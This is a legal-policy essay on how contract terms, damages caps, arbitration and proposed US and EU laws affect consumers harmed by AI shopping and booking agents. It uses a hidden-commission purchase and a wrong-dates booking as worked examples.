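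In 2025, the European Law Institute, an independent body of lawyers, published principles and model rules on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. The rules are non-binding proposals for legislators. They generally attribute an assistant's actions to the consumer who uses it. If adopted, they would leave the traveler whose assistant booked the wrong dates bound to the airline and the hotel, which would make the traveler's claim against the operator more important.

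The European Commission is also planning a Digital Fairness Act to update EU consumer law. Its 2025 public consultation included manipulative design and unfair personalization, both of which are relevant to agents that steer their users. The Act is not yet law, so an operator must still comply with the existing directives.

The US FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The reported requests do not suggest that it is examining commissions or claims of loyalty.

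### What happens to "works only for you"

The table shows how these rules apply to the operator's terms if the user saw the slogan, relied on it and pays for the service.

| Clause | UK | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We are not your fiduciary" | Probably stands, unless the operator would otherwise owe loyalty (untested) | Depends on national law and the fairness test (untested) | Does not settle the question if the operator behaves like a legal agent |
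| "You must check everything" | Cannot reduce the duty of reasonable care | Cannot lower the expected quality of the service without separate consent | Probably stands for ordinary mistakes |
| "We are not liable for any loss" | Falls for carelessness and for breaking the promise in the slogan | Falls for the remedies in Directive 2019/770, and is probably unfair as to damages | Falls for fraud, willful injury and gross negligence, but probably stands for ordinary mistakes |
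| $100 cap | Must be fair, and no lower than the price | Must be fair, and a court cannot rewrite it | Falls for willful injury, but probably stands for ordinary mistakes |
| "These terms are the entire agreement" | Cannot keep the slogan out | Cannot keep advertising out when a court judges the quality of the service | May keep the slogan out of the contract, but does not defeat a claim for fraud or false advertising |

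British and California law differ most on the wrong-dates trip. A British traveler can get past the exclusion by proving carelessness, but must then show that the $100 cap is unfair. The operator would argue that it could not offer a $96 subscription with unlimited liability. The traveler would reply that the operator chose to let its software spend $3,000 without confirming the dates, and was better placed to prevent or insure against the mistake. A court could reasonably decide either way. In California, the traveler would probably lose before the court considered the cap.

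Location matters less for the $450 purchase because a misleading slogan is unlawful in all three places. The main uncertainty is how courts would interpret the slogan. None of the court decisions above concerned an AI agent, and a judge might think that "works only for you" promises less than LendEDU's claim to be objective and unbiased. A more exact promise, such as "we never take money from sellers", would remove most of that doubt.

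An operator can also avoid much of this liability by promising less. If it advertises "a free shopping agent, paid for by sellers" and shows its commission and the cheaper offer before each purchase, it misleads nobody, and consumer law generally lets it keep the $20. These rules can hold a company to a claim of loyalty, but they do not require loyalty from a company that makes no such claim.

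## Damages caps, arbitration and proof

An operator can owe its users loyalty, accept liability for disloyalty, and still pay almost nothing when it breaks the duty. To recover anything, a user has to notice the breach, decide that a claim is worth the trouble, and prove what happened. Terms of service can make each of these steps less likely, and a liability cap limits what the few successful users receive.

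### What each remedy is worth

A court can order compensation, make the operator give up its gain (disgorgement), or undo a contract so that each side returns what it received (rescission). The table shows what a user could claim from the operator in the two examples and how two common clauses affect the claim.

| Remedy | $450 purchase | Wrong-dates trip | "No indirect damages" | $100 cap on total liability |
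|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $25 | $3,000 | Removes knock-on losses, but probably neither of these sums | Leaves the $25, cuts the $3,000 to $100 |
| Rescission | The operator's fee, if any | The operator's fee, if any | Probably no effect | No effect on a fee under $100 |
| Disgorgement | $20, if the operator owed loyalty | Nothing | Probably no effect | Leaves the $20 |

Indirect losses follow from the user's particular circumstances, such as wages lost because the replacement trip extended into a working week. The $25 should count as a direct loss, but the $3,000 is less certain. American courts often treat losses on a customer's dealings with other companies as indirect, and the traveler paid the $3,000 to an airline and a hotel. The traveler can reply that booking the right trip with those companies was the purpose of the service.

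Many of these clauses also exclude "lost profits", meaning profits the user failed to make, such as a freelancer's fee, so the exclusion does not cover the operator's $20. A clause that mentions only damages arguably does not limit disgorgement either. A cap on "total liability" is broader and probably does, much as the words "personally liable" let Pamela Pearson keep her dividends in *Caldicott*. Pearson still had to return the shares, which suggests a cap may not stop a court from undoing a sale if the operator sold its own goods to the user.

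A cap on total liability also covers repeated breaches. Under a $100 cap, a user who overpays by $25 on each of ten purchases loses $250 but can recover only $100. From the fifth purchase on, the operator can steer that user without owing any more.

### The expected cost of a breach

The operator's expected payout for one breach is roughly:

d × c × min(L, K)

- d is the chance that the user detects the breach.
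- c is the chance that a user who knows about it claims and wins.
- L is the sum the user could recover if there were no cap.
- K is the cap, and min(L, K) is whichever of the two is smaller.

If 5% of users notice the hidden commission in the $450 purchase, and 2% of those claim and win $25 each, the operator's expected payout per purchase is 0.05 × 0.02 × $25, or 2.5 cents, against a gain of $20. These percentages are made up for illustration. Over a million purchases, 50,000 users would notice and 1,000 of them would win, so the operator would pay $25,000 and earn $20 million.

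Abolishing the $100 cap would change nothing, because a successful user would receive only $25. The operator is protected mainly because users seldom notice the breach and rarely sue. Even if detection and successful claims were each ten times as likely, the expected payout would be only $2.50. To cancel out the $20 gain under the original assumptions, each successful user would have to receive $20,000. Only punitive damages could come near that amount, but if a court enforced the cap, the expected payout could not exceed 10 cents, however bad the conduct.

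The cap has a much larger effect in the wrong-dates trip, where it removes $2,900 of a $3,000 claim. The traveler will discover the mistake at the airport, if not before, so d is close to 1. If one in five affected travelers claimed and won, the cap would cut the expected payout from $600 to $20. The payout would probably fall further, since fewer people would bother to claim $100 than $3,000.

A damages cap weakens the operator's incentive to be careful. Suppose its agent books the wrong dates once in every 1,000 trips, and a confirmation screen would prevent the mistake but cost the operator $1 a booking in lost sales. The mistakes cost travelers an average of $3 a booking, so the screen is worth having. An operator that had to compensate every traveler in full would add it. With damages capped at $100 per traveler, the mistakes cost the operator at most 10 cents a booking, so it saves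 money by leaving the screen out.

The formula leaves out legal costs, regulators' fines and the customers an operator loses when people hear about its conduct. Any of these could cost the operator more than compensation. But fines and lost customers also depend on somebody finding out what it did.

### One case for everyone

If a single case could recover money for all million users, it would matter much less whether each user noticed, because one journalist, former employee or regulator could uncover the whole scheme. If every scheme that came to light led to full compensation, an operator that was caught would pay $25 million against a gain of $20 million. The expected payout would match or exceed the gain only if the chance of detection were at least 80% (0.8 × $25 million = $20 million).

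If the court ordered only disgorgement, detection would have to be certain to deter a breach. An operator that hands back its $20 million gain breaks even, so any chance of escaping detection makes the scheme worth trying. Under a rule like the one in ERISA, the US pension statute, the operator would owe both its gain and the loss it caused, $45 million in total, and a 44% chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

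All these thresholds hold only if the case is certain to succeed. If only half of such cases succeeded, full compensation could never deter the scheme, because the expected payout would be at most $12.5 million even if detection were certain. Disgorgement removes the incentive to cheat only for operators that expect to be caught. Its more practical advantage is that it is easier to prove, because the operator's accounts show what it earned in commissions, whereas each user's loss depends on a cheaper offer that may have disappeared.

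### Arbitration, class waivers and deadlines

A class-action waiver prevents users from bringing this collective case privately and leaves a million separate claims of $25 each. A lawyer who took a quarter of the recovery would earn $6.25 million from a $25 million class action, enough to pay for expert witnesses and years of work, but only $6.25 from one user's claim.

Arbitration by itself does not necessarily hurt users. It can be cheaper and less formal than a lawsuit, and OpenAI's terms let users take small claims to court instead. But arbitration is usually private, so other users may never learn that one of them won, and the decision normally does not bind the operator in the next case. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable*, a law firm's post about ChatGPT's terms, notes that users must also contact the company before they start any legal action. This requirement may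 settle some complaints quickly, but it also adds a stage at which a person with $25 at stake may give up.

Some law firms have responded to class waivers by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once, so that the company owes separate fees for each. OpenAI's terms reduce this pressure by grouping similar claims into batches of up to 50. A full batch of claims over the $450 purchase is worth $1,250, which would barely cover a lawyer's fee for preparing the first claim. A full batch of wrong-dates claims is worth $150,000 without the cap and $5,000 with it.

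Regulators never agreed to the terms, so they can still bring a case on behalf of the public. They matter much more for the hidden commission than for the booking error, because an individual would have good reason to sue over the error without the cap.

Some contracts also set a short period for bringing claims. This lowers c and gives the most protection to operators whose breaches are hard to discover. If users have one year from the purchase, the traveler, who learns about the wrong dates within weeks, has plenty of time. But if half of the users who discover the commission do so after more than a year, the deadline cuts the expected payout from 2.5 cents to 1.25 cents.

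A deadline would also weaken a collective case. If the scheme came to light after five years of steady sales, users could claim only for the last year's purchases, so the operator would face $5 million in compensation and keep the gains from the first four years. Courts sometimes pause a deadline while a defendant conceals its wrongdoing, but users have to prove the concealment.

### Action logs as proof

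A user who suspects steering has to prove that the agent could have bought the same item for $425. The receipt shows only the $450 price paid, and the cheaper seller may have changed its price an hour later. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe agents as making decisions that users cannot "see, trace, reverse, or easily explain". They argue that protecting consumers requires the technical ability to trace what an agent did across platforms.

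For a shopping agent, a useful log would record the user's instructions, the offers the agent found and their prices, any commission that affected the ranking, the system prompt in force at the time, and what the user saw before paying. A log of only completed purchases would show which seller the agent chose but not why. For the trip booked on the wrong dates, the important entries are the dates the traveler asked for and the dates on any confirmation screen. These entries could also protect an honest operator if they showed that the traveler typed the wrong month.

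A detailed log creates a privacy risk because it may record a person's health, debts and travel plans. An operator could reduce the risk by giving the user a copy and deleting its own once the deadline for claims has passed.

Courts can order companies to hand over the records they hold. A February newsletter from the law firm Benesch (2026) lists a New York judge's order that OpenAI produce 20 million user logs in a copyright case. But a court can't order an operator to produce a log it never kept, and sometimes it can only draw conclusions from the log's absence.

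In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable in negligence for a wrong answer from its website chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already traveled. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because its real policy did not allow applications after travel. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

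Moffatt could prove what the chatbot had written because they had kept a screenshot. The size of the discount was harder to prove. Moffatt told the tribunal that an employee had quoted a fare of about C$380 each way over the phone. Air Canada was in the best position to show the correct fare but offered no figure, so the tribunal inferred that the airline's evidence would not have helped its case and accepted Moffatt's number.

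A user could make the same argument against an operator that produces no record of the offers its agent rejected. Some initial evidence would help, such as the phone quote Moffatt had. A screenshot of the $425 offer would be better still, but few users will have one.

Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract, but the defense failed because the airline described the terms to the tribunal without providing a copy. The case therefore does not settle whether a properly presented exclusion would have protected the airline. The case is more useful against terms that tell users to check everything, because the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of Air Canada's website against another. The tribunal also rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

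Moffatt had no lawyer, and the tribunal decided the case on written evidence. He paid C$125 in fees, which Air Canada had to repay. A procedure like this raises c considerably for the wrong-dates traveler. It would be less helpful to someone who has lost $25 and must first risk five times that amount in fees.

Missing records can hurt companies too. *If You Don't Keep Good Records*, by the American law professor Eric Goldman, describes a 2026 ruling in *White v. PayPal*, a case about PayPal's shopping tool Honey. Goldman reports that the court refused arbitration for several groups of users because PayPal, which had to prove they had agreed to arbitrate, could not show what they had seen when they signed up. In the $450 purchase, the user has to prove the cheaper offer, so a missing log mostly helps the operator.

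### How unenforceable terms discourage claims

Users may also give up because the contract appears to rule out their claim. Furth-Matzkin (2019), in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, tested this with leases in Massachusetts, where landlords cannot exclude liability for negligence, though many try. Furth-Matzkin had earlier found at least one unenforceable clause in 51 of 70 sampled Massachusetts leases.

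In the first experiment, 397 Massachusetts residents read and signed one of three imaginary leases. One made the landlord liable for negligence, another excluded that liability, and the third did not mention it. The participants then imagined that they had complained about a leaking roof, that two months later rain had come through and ruined their television, and that a repair would cost $200. They described in their own words what they would do.

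In the second experiment, 105 people could search the web before answering whether the landlord had to pay, and would get a $2 bonus if they were right. In the third, half of the 405 participants received a plain explanation of the law before deciding what to do.

| Result | Lease accepts liability | Lease is silent | Lease excludes liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay for the damage themselves (first experiment) | 2% | 16% | 23% |
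| Thought the landlord had to pay (second) | 89% | 72% | 32% |
| Searched the web (second) | 66% | 91% | 57% |
| Would pay themselves, without legal information (third) | 3% | 13% | 22% |
| Would pay themselves, with legal information (third) | 2% | 3% | 5% |

The unenforceable clause discouraged people from checking their rights, and checking did not fully correct its effect. Only 52% of those who had the clause and searched the web concluded that the landlord had to pay. The plain explanation worked much better, raising the share of people with the clause who thought they would probably win in court from 25% to 74%.

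The results also suggest that an operator that wants users to claim what it owes them would have to tell them they can, not just delete the bad clause. In the first experiment, the share of people who would pay for the damage themselves was only seven percentage points higher when the lease excluded the landlord's liability than when it didn't mention it. Both shares were far higher than when the lease accepted liability.

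People may behave differently when they have actually lost money, and they read leases more carefully than an app's terms. A clause cannot discourage a user who never reads it, but some people read their contract only when something goes wrong. In an earlier survey by Furth-Matzkin, 51% of Massachusetts tenants who had experienced a problem with their rental said the problem had led them to look at the lease. AI users can also ask a chatbot whether a clause is enforceable. This may work better than the web searches in the experiment, though the chatbot might belong to the company they want to sue.

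The experiments support the SEC's view that an unenforceable clause can do harm even if nobody ever takes it to court.

In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers report four studies in which people judged cases where a seller had lied and the buyer had signed a contract without reading it. The fine print contradicted the lie, much as an operator's terms might contradict its slogan. Respondents without legal training, unlike those with it, thought that the buyers had consented and that courts would enforce the written terms.

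The small print also made people less willing to sue, complain or tell others what had happened. This lowers d as well as c, because users often learn about a hidden practice from other customers. It also makes reputation a weaker deterrent than operators might suggest. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers found that telling people about consumer protection law changed their views but did not completely undo the small print's effect. This result is less encouraging than those of the lease experiments, and the study is closer to the situation of a user who signed up because of a false slogan.

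### How AI companies' terms have fared in court

The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. In its November 2025 response, OpenAI pointed to the part of its terms that limits liability and has users accept that they use ChatGPT "at your sole risk", according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, an NBC News report carried by 1001rss. In a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025), the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to work.

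OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said the chat history showed that the chatbot had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Chat logs can therefore be evidence for the company that holds them as well as for the person suing it.

KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that the lawsuits were still before a San Francisco court in November 2026, with OpenAI's liability undecided. The terms look like a weak defense in *Raine*, partly because California generally lets minors cancel contracts. A ruling might reveal little about the $450 purchase, since courts are usually less willing to enforce liability limits for a death than for a small financial loss.

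Two federal judges in California refused in 2026 to hold users to xAI's terms. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a user of the Grok chatbot accused xAI of disclosing private information, and the company tried to move the case to Texas, as its terms required. On August 13 Judge Beth Labson Freeman held that neither the sign-up page nor the chat screen gave users clear enough notice of the terms, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid*. The sign-up page's notice was in small white and gray text on a black background. It came after a line for people who already had an account, where a new user would probably stop reading.

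Judge Noël Wise adopted that reasoning on October 22 in *Rose v. X.AI*. Devin Rose paid $30 for a month of SuperGrok, a paid version of the chatbot. He alleges that xAI did not make clear that the subscription would renew, and that he paid for three more months before he could work out how to cancel it. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) explains that Wise refused to send his proposed class action to arbitration but did not decide whether xAI had done anything wrong.

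A damages cap would hardly affect Rose's claim. The three extra months cost him $90, and the cap in xAI's April 2026 terms is at least $100. Arbitration would have been far more useful to xAI, because it could have kept Rose from suing on behalf of every other subscriber in the same position.

If a user never accepted the terms, the company cannot enforce the damages cap, exclusions or arbitration clause in them. But the user also loses any helpful promise in those terms and has to rely on the company's advertising or the general law.

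Companies can easily avoid this problem. Goldman writes in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* that the changes xAI needed to make were trivially easy, such as putting the notice above the sign-up buttons or requiring a second click. Proskauer reports that in February 2026 a judge in Indiana enforced an arbitration clause against a scam victim who had accepted the terms on a Bitcoin machine's screen. That case did not involve AI, but an operator that makes users tick a box can expect a similar result.

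A clause can still fail if the company keeps too much power to change it. In August 2026 a federal appeals court considered a rent-payment website whose terms let the company change them at any time and bound tenants to the new version as soon as they visited the site. Goldman explains that the majority refused to enforce the arbitration clause because the company could escape its own obligations at any time. OpenAI's promise of 30 days' notice before harmful changes should make its terms safer from this argument. Goldman told KQED that courts remain "inconsistent" on whether updated terms bind existing users.

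Users who avoid arbitration can still lose in court. In another 2026 case, Microsoft failed to force ChatGPT users to arbitrate their claims about its cloud computing deal with OpenAI, but Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that the judge dismissed the proposed class's antitrust claim.

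## AI laws and bills that bar contracting out

Legislators can remove some of these obstacles with a law that overrides the contract, and several have proposed one for AI. But their measures tend to protect only a duty or only the liability for breaking it, and an operator that escapes either one can avoid paying a user.

### Duties under the AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on June 29, 2026, and introduced it in the U.S. Senate as S. 5051 on July 21. Much of the bill is about competition. Online services with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers would have to let users send an agent of their choice to shop, post or change settings for them. A company offering such an agent would have to register with the FTC, and the agent would owe its user certain duties.

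Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, gives the example of an Amazon customer who sends an independent agent to shop on the site. If the customer instead used Alexa, Amazon's own assistant, Amazon would have to make sure Alexa served the customer's interests and not the company's.

Section 3(g) of the draft lists the duties. An agent must:

- take reasonable steps to keep the user's data private and secure;
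- not handle the user's purchases, accounts or other online dealings in a way that benefits the agent at the user's expense, causes the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations;
- use the user's data only as the delegated service requires, and never for advertising, profiling or sale;
- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person;
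- keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user on request;
- not pass its authority to another company or its AI system without the user's express and specific permission.

These duties cover both loyalty and care. Booking the trip for the wrong dates goes against the user's directions, and a prudent person would have checked the dates before paying. The $450 purchase is also a breach. The draft forbids the "custodial user agent", its term for the software, from benefiting at the user's expense. The $20 commission goes to the operator, but a court would probably read that term to include the company behind the software. Even if it did not, the $25 overpayment is a foreseeable harm to the user.

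The bill defines a custodial user agent as one that a user has authorized to deal with a large online platform, so an agent that buys only from small shops' own websites might owe its users nothing under the bill.

Under the draft, no contract, terms of service or user consent could remove or weaken an operator's duties. A court would also have to ignore any inconsistent terms of service when deciding what a user could reasonably expect. An operator that wrote "the agent may prefer sellers that pay us" in its terms could not argue that users should have expected to pay more.

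The bill does not seem to have changed much between June and July. According to the U.S. Senate record, the introduced version has 25 pages, like the draft, and Warner is its only sponsor. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the introduced version as having the same main duties, the ban on waivers, and penalties that the FTC can count per user.

### A duty on software

The ban on waivers stops an operator from denying the duties, narrowing them, or getting users to consent in advance to a breach. Unlike ERISA, the US pension statute, it does not mention liability, so an operator could keep its $100 liability cap and argue that the cap leaves every duty intact.

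The draft also leaves unclear whom a user could hold to the duties, because it places them on the agent, which it defines as software. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that a duty assigned to software would be unenforceable, and want companies to bear any duty of loyalty.

The draft requires the company only to "establish and maintain reasonable measures" to make sure its agents comply. If an agent breaks a duty anyway, the draft attributes the breach to the company only when there is "a pattern or practice of violations". The draft would not need this separate, weaker duty if companies already owed the full duties, but law firms have blurred the difference. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) lists the ban on harming users as binding both agents and their providers, and Davis Wright Tremaine writes that the duties "effectively" bind providers.

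The operator in the $450 purchase would probably still breach the weaker duty. A million similar purchases are a pattern on any reading, and an operator that designed its agent to follow commissions has not taken reasonable measures.

The wrong-dates trip, by contrast, is one mistake and not a pattern, and an operator that tested its agent properly has met its own duty. The draft does not define "pattern", so the FTC might find one if the agent books the wrong dates once in every 1,000 trips, though the operator would call that a low error rate. This part of the bill is sensibly harsher on steering than on honest mistakes, but it makes no company responsible for the breach of duty to the traveler.

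The draft is less consistent about removing companies from the FTC's register. One provision lets the FTC deregister any company whose agent "has violated" a duty, which could mean a single violation. Another counts violations against the company only if there is a pattern of them. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* says the FTC may deregister companies with repeat violations, so Warner's staff appear to have intended to require a pattern.

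### Enforcement by the FTC

The bill would expose operators to large fines. It treats a violation as a breach of an FTC rule, and the FTC must count each affected user as a separate violation when it assesses a fine. In 2025 the maximum penalty for breaking an FTC rule was $53,088 per violation. No court would order that much for each of a million overcharges of $25, since the total would be about $53 billion. But a fine of $500 per user would outweigh the operator's gain of $20 per user even if the FTC caught only one such operator in 20.

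The FTC could also recover money for users. Federal law lets it ask a court for refunds and damages when a company has broken an FTC rule, and the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG* did not remove that power. The user who overpaid might therefore get the $25 back, but only if the FTC chose to sue.

Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft AI AGENT Act gives them no right to sue, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes only FTC enforcement in the introduced version. By contrast, another bill in the same package would let survivors of child sexual abuse sue when someone uses their likeness in AI-generated abuse material, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026).

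Some users might still be able to sue under state law, because the bill overrides only state laws that are inconsistent with it. California, for example, lets people who have lost money sue over business practices that break other laws, including federal ones. But they can generally recover only what the company took from them. In the $450 purchase, the extra $25 went to the seller, so the user would not recover much from the operator.

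Goodman notes that in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire the heads of independent agencies such as the FTC. A more political FTC might register and punish companies according to their standing with the White House. This would matter less if users could enforce the duties themselves.

Certification could weaken enforcement further. The FTC may recognize independent bodies to certify agents, and a certified agent is presumed to comply unless the FTC rebuts that presumption. No certification body may get most of its revenue from a single agent company or large platform. But a body funded entirely by the industry would still qualify if no one company provided more than half its revenue, and it would have a financial incentive to certify the companies that pay it.

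### Objections to the bill

Davis Wright Tremaine's main complaint is that it is unclear who pays when an agent makes a mistake. An agent told to "book a good hotel in New York" could choose one much more expensive than the user had in mind. It might also invent a fact, or follow an instruction that a dishonest seller has hidden on a web page. The bill does not divide these losses among the user, the seller, the platform and the company offering the agent, or settle when an agent's actions legally bind the user.

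The draft comes closest to addressing this problem in a provision that would set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways to prevent harm from agents that act because of fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". The provision refers to harms to businesses and the government but not to consumers, so it is unclear whether even the group's proposals would help the traveler with the wrong dates.

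Goodman doubts that anyone can yet check whether an agent has been faithful. Developers cannot produce a reliable record of why an agent acted as it did, and when several agents work together, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them. An agent also has to guess how its user weighs price against quality, status and ethics, and a mistaken guess may look the same as deliberate steering.

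This is a strong objection to policing every choice an agent makes, but it matters less for the $450 purchase. The evidence would be a commission agreement, a system prompt and a ranking formula, all of which people wrote. An investigator could also give the agent the same requests with and without the commission and compare its choices. The draft's record-keeping duty would help less than it should, because it covers "actions taken on the user's behalf", and an operator could argue that this includes the purchase but not the $425 offer the agent passed over.

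The bill could also disrupt services that depend on advertising. OpenAI chooses ads in ChatGPT partly from users' past chats, and an agent covered by the bill could not use its data that way. Davis Wright Tremaine expects companies to turn to subscriptions and flat fees, which might reduce conflicts of interest. But much of the burden would fall on people who use free agents because they cannot afford a subscription.

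Warner's office thinks companies could still show ads matched to the context rather than to the person. This seems to conflict with the draft. A request such as "find me running shoes" is data the user has provided, and the draft forbids using such data for advertising if it can be linked to the user. The office also suggests affiliate links might be acceptable if the agent does not put its own interests above the user's. This fits the draft better, because an agent that chose the cheapest suitable seller and then collected a commission would not have harmed anyone.

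The draft's ban on consent may go too far. If an agent shows the user both offers and explains the commission, and the user picks the $450 seller for its faster delivery, the purchase should be lawful because the agent is following the user's directions. But the draft gives no effect to the standing permission described earlier, in which the user agreed in advance to a small detriment by letting the agent spend up to 5% more with a seller that pays the operator. The Advisers Act also bans waivers, but an investment adviser can keep a conflict of interest if the client understands and accepts it.

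A complete ban has the advantage of not encouraging operators to seek consent, since they are good at getting people to tap "accept". But some users would sensibly accept slightly higher prices in exchange for a free agent, and the bill would deny them that choice. The Restatement's rule, which allows informed consent to a specific type of transaction, seems a better compromise.

Under the draft, even a person who runs an agent for their own use counts as a provider and would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use the new access. The duty of loyalty would serve little purpose for someone running free software on a home computer, because they have no conflict of interest with themselves.

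### The Stanford proposal

In their August 2026 brief, Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that Congress impose a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers, which avoids the problem of placing a duty on software. The duty would cover only the task a user has delegated. An operator would owe loyalty when choosing a hotel for a user, for example, but not when setting the price of its own subscription.

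They propose at least four obligations for these companies:

- Disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions, such as a referral fee or a share of revenue.
- Make sure the agent does not steer users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
- Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use.
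- Get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, or before acting in sensitive areas that the law defines, such as financial services.

The operator in the $450 purchase would break the disclosure rule because it never told the user about the commission. Whether it would also break the rule on steering depends on what "materially" means. A statute based on the proposal would need to specify whether a court should consider one user's $25 loss or the total that all users lost.

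The rule on high-stakes actions could help the traveler. Genasci Smith and colleagues reject requiring approval at every step, because that would defeat the purpose of an agent, and reserve approval for actions where a mistake would be especially severe and hard to reverse. A non-refundable $3,000 booking arguably qualifies. If it does not, the traveler gets little from the proposal, which is mostly about loyalty.

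On data, they rely on a strict rule from agency law. A lawyer who trades stocks using a client's confidential information breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. Likewise, an operator would need its users' informed consent to study their purchases for an advantage over competitors. This approach is more flexible than Warner's draft, which would not let users consent to such a use.

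The proposal would start with industries that already have fiduciary duties, particularly healthcare and finance. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite these industries as evidence that companies can manage duties to both clients and shareholders. The proposal might therefore not cover an ordinary shopping agent until a later law extended it.

They do not expect private lawsuits alone to solve the problem, because steering is hard to see and costs each user little. They also want companies to notify the FTC of unauthorized actions, financial damage and serious departures from users' instructions. They point out that Warner's draft tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to identify or develop standards for verifying what a user has authorized, but does not require companies to follow those standards. Congress could fix this by making compliance a condition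 of registration.

However, the brief does not address exculpation clauses or liability caps. If Congress enacted only the four obligations, an operator could accept the fiduciary role and try to exclude liability for breaching its duties, as English trustees do.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced another U.S. Senate bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, in September 2025. It would create a federal version of product liability law for AI. It deals directly with the clauses that Warner's draft leaves alone, but is weaker where that draft is strong.

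Section 201 prohibits terms that waive any right, forbid "any forum or procedure", or unreasonably limit liability for harm the bill covers. Courts could not enforce such terms. The prohibition applies to contracts with consumers, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The forum and procedure wording appears to cover clauses that bar users from going to court or bringing a class action. Operators would probably contest that reading, because the US Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly to override an arbitration agreement.

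The bill would allow reasonable limits on liability but does not define "reasonable." A $100 cap would look unreasonable against a $3,000 loss, especially if the user could not choose other terms. A higher cap on a free service might be reasonable.

Individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue for damages, restitution and reasonable legal fees. Recovering fees would make small claims much more attractive to lawyers. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. A user who learned about the hidden commission three years after the purchase could still bring a claim.

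A claimant could also sue a company for putting a prohibited clause in its terms, since the bill treats a breach of section 201 as a violation in its own right. An operator would take a risk just by including the clause, as with the SEC's approach to hedge clauses.

The bill counts financial injury as harm, which matters most for the two examples. It lets users sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, or a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. In the wrong-dates trip, the traveler could argue that a careful developer would have added a confirmation screen. The traveler would have to prove that the agent was "not reasonably safe" without one. That phrase is an odd fit for booking software, but it might still apply because the bill covers financial harm.

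The same test is a poor fit for the $450 purchase because the agent was not unsafe in any ordinary sense. The user would have a stronger claim based on the operator's advertising. Under the bill, an express warranty includes any "material, positive statement, affirmation of fact, promise, or description" about the product. The phrase "Works only for you" could qualify, and an agent that chooses a product because of a commission does not match that description. The user could then claim the $25 regardless of what the operator's terms said about liability.

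Although the bill would preserve liability for breaking a promise of loyalty, it contains no duty of loyalty. The warranty claim would fail if the operator had made no promise, or had advertised "a free shopping agent, paid for by sellers".

The operator might also argue that it is only a deployer, a company that uses or operates an AI system. Deployers are liable as developers only if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it. A court must usually dismiss a deployer that did neither if the developer is available to answer for the harm. An operator that designed and coded its own shopping agent should count as the agent's developer, even if another company trained the model.

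The result is less clear for a company that adds one line to a ready-made agent's system prompt telling it to prefer certain sellers. A modification counts only if the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it, and developers that sell configurable agents expect customers to write such instructions. The company could therefore escape liability, while the developer could argue that the slogan was not its own.

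wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act*, a page that tracks the bill, lists its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025 as the latest action. Warner's bill went to the Commerce Committee. Both will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has already enacted a firm ban on contracting out, but it covers a narrower set of losses. Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new product liability law, applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that already barred producers from excluding their liability by contract. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether people install them or use them online. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

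Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law may limit or exclude a company's liability to the injured person. If an AI agent controlled someone's heating and a defect caused the pipes to freeze and flood the house, a contract capping liability at $100 would not limit the claim. The injured person would have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone had been careless.

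The directive would not help in either example. People can claim for death or personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. Other financial losses count only if they follow from one of these. The $25 overpayment and the $3,000 trip do not, so both are pure economic loss. The directive's preamble states that such loss should not trigger liability by itself.

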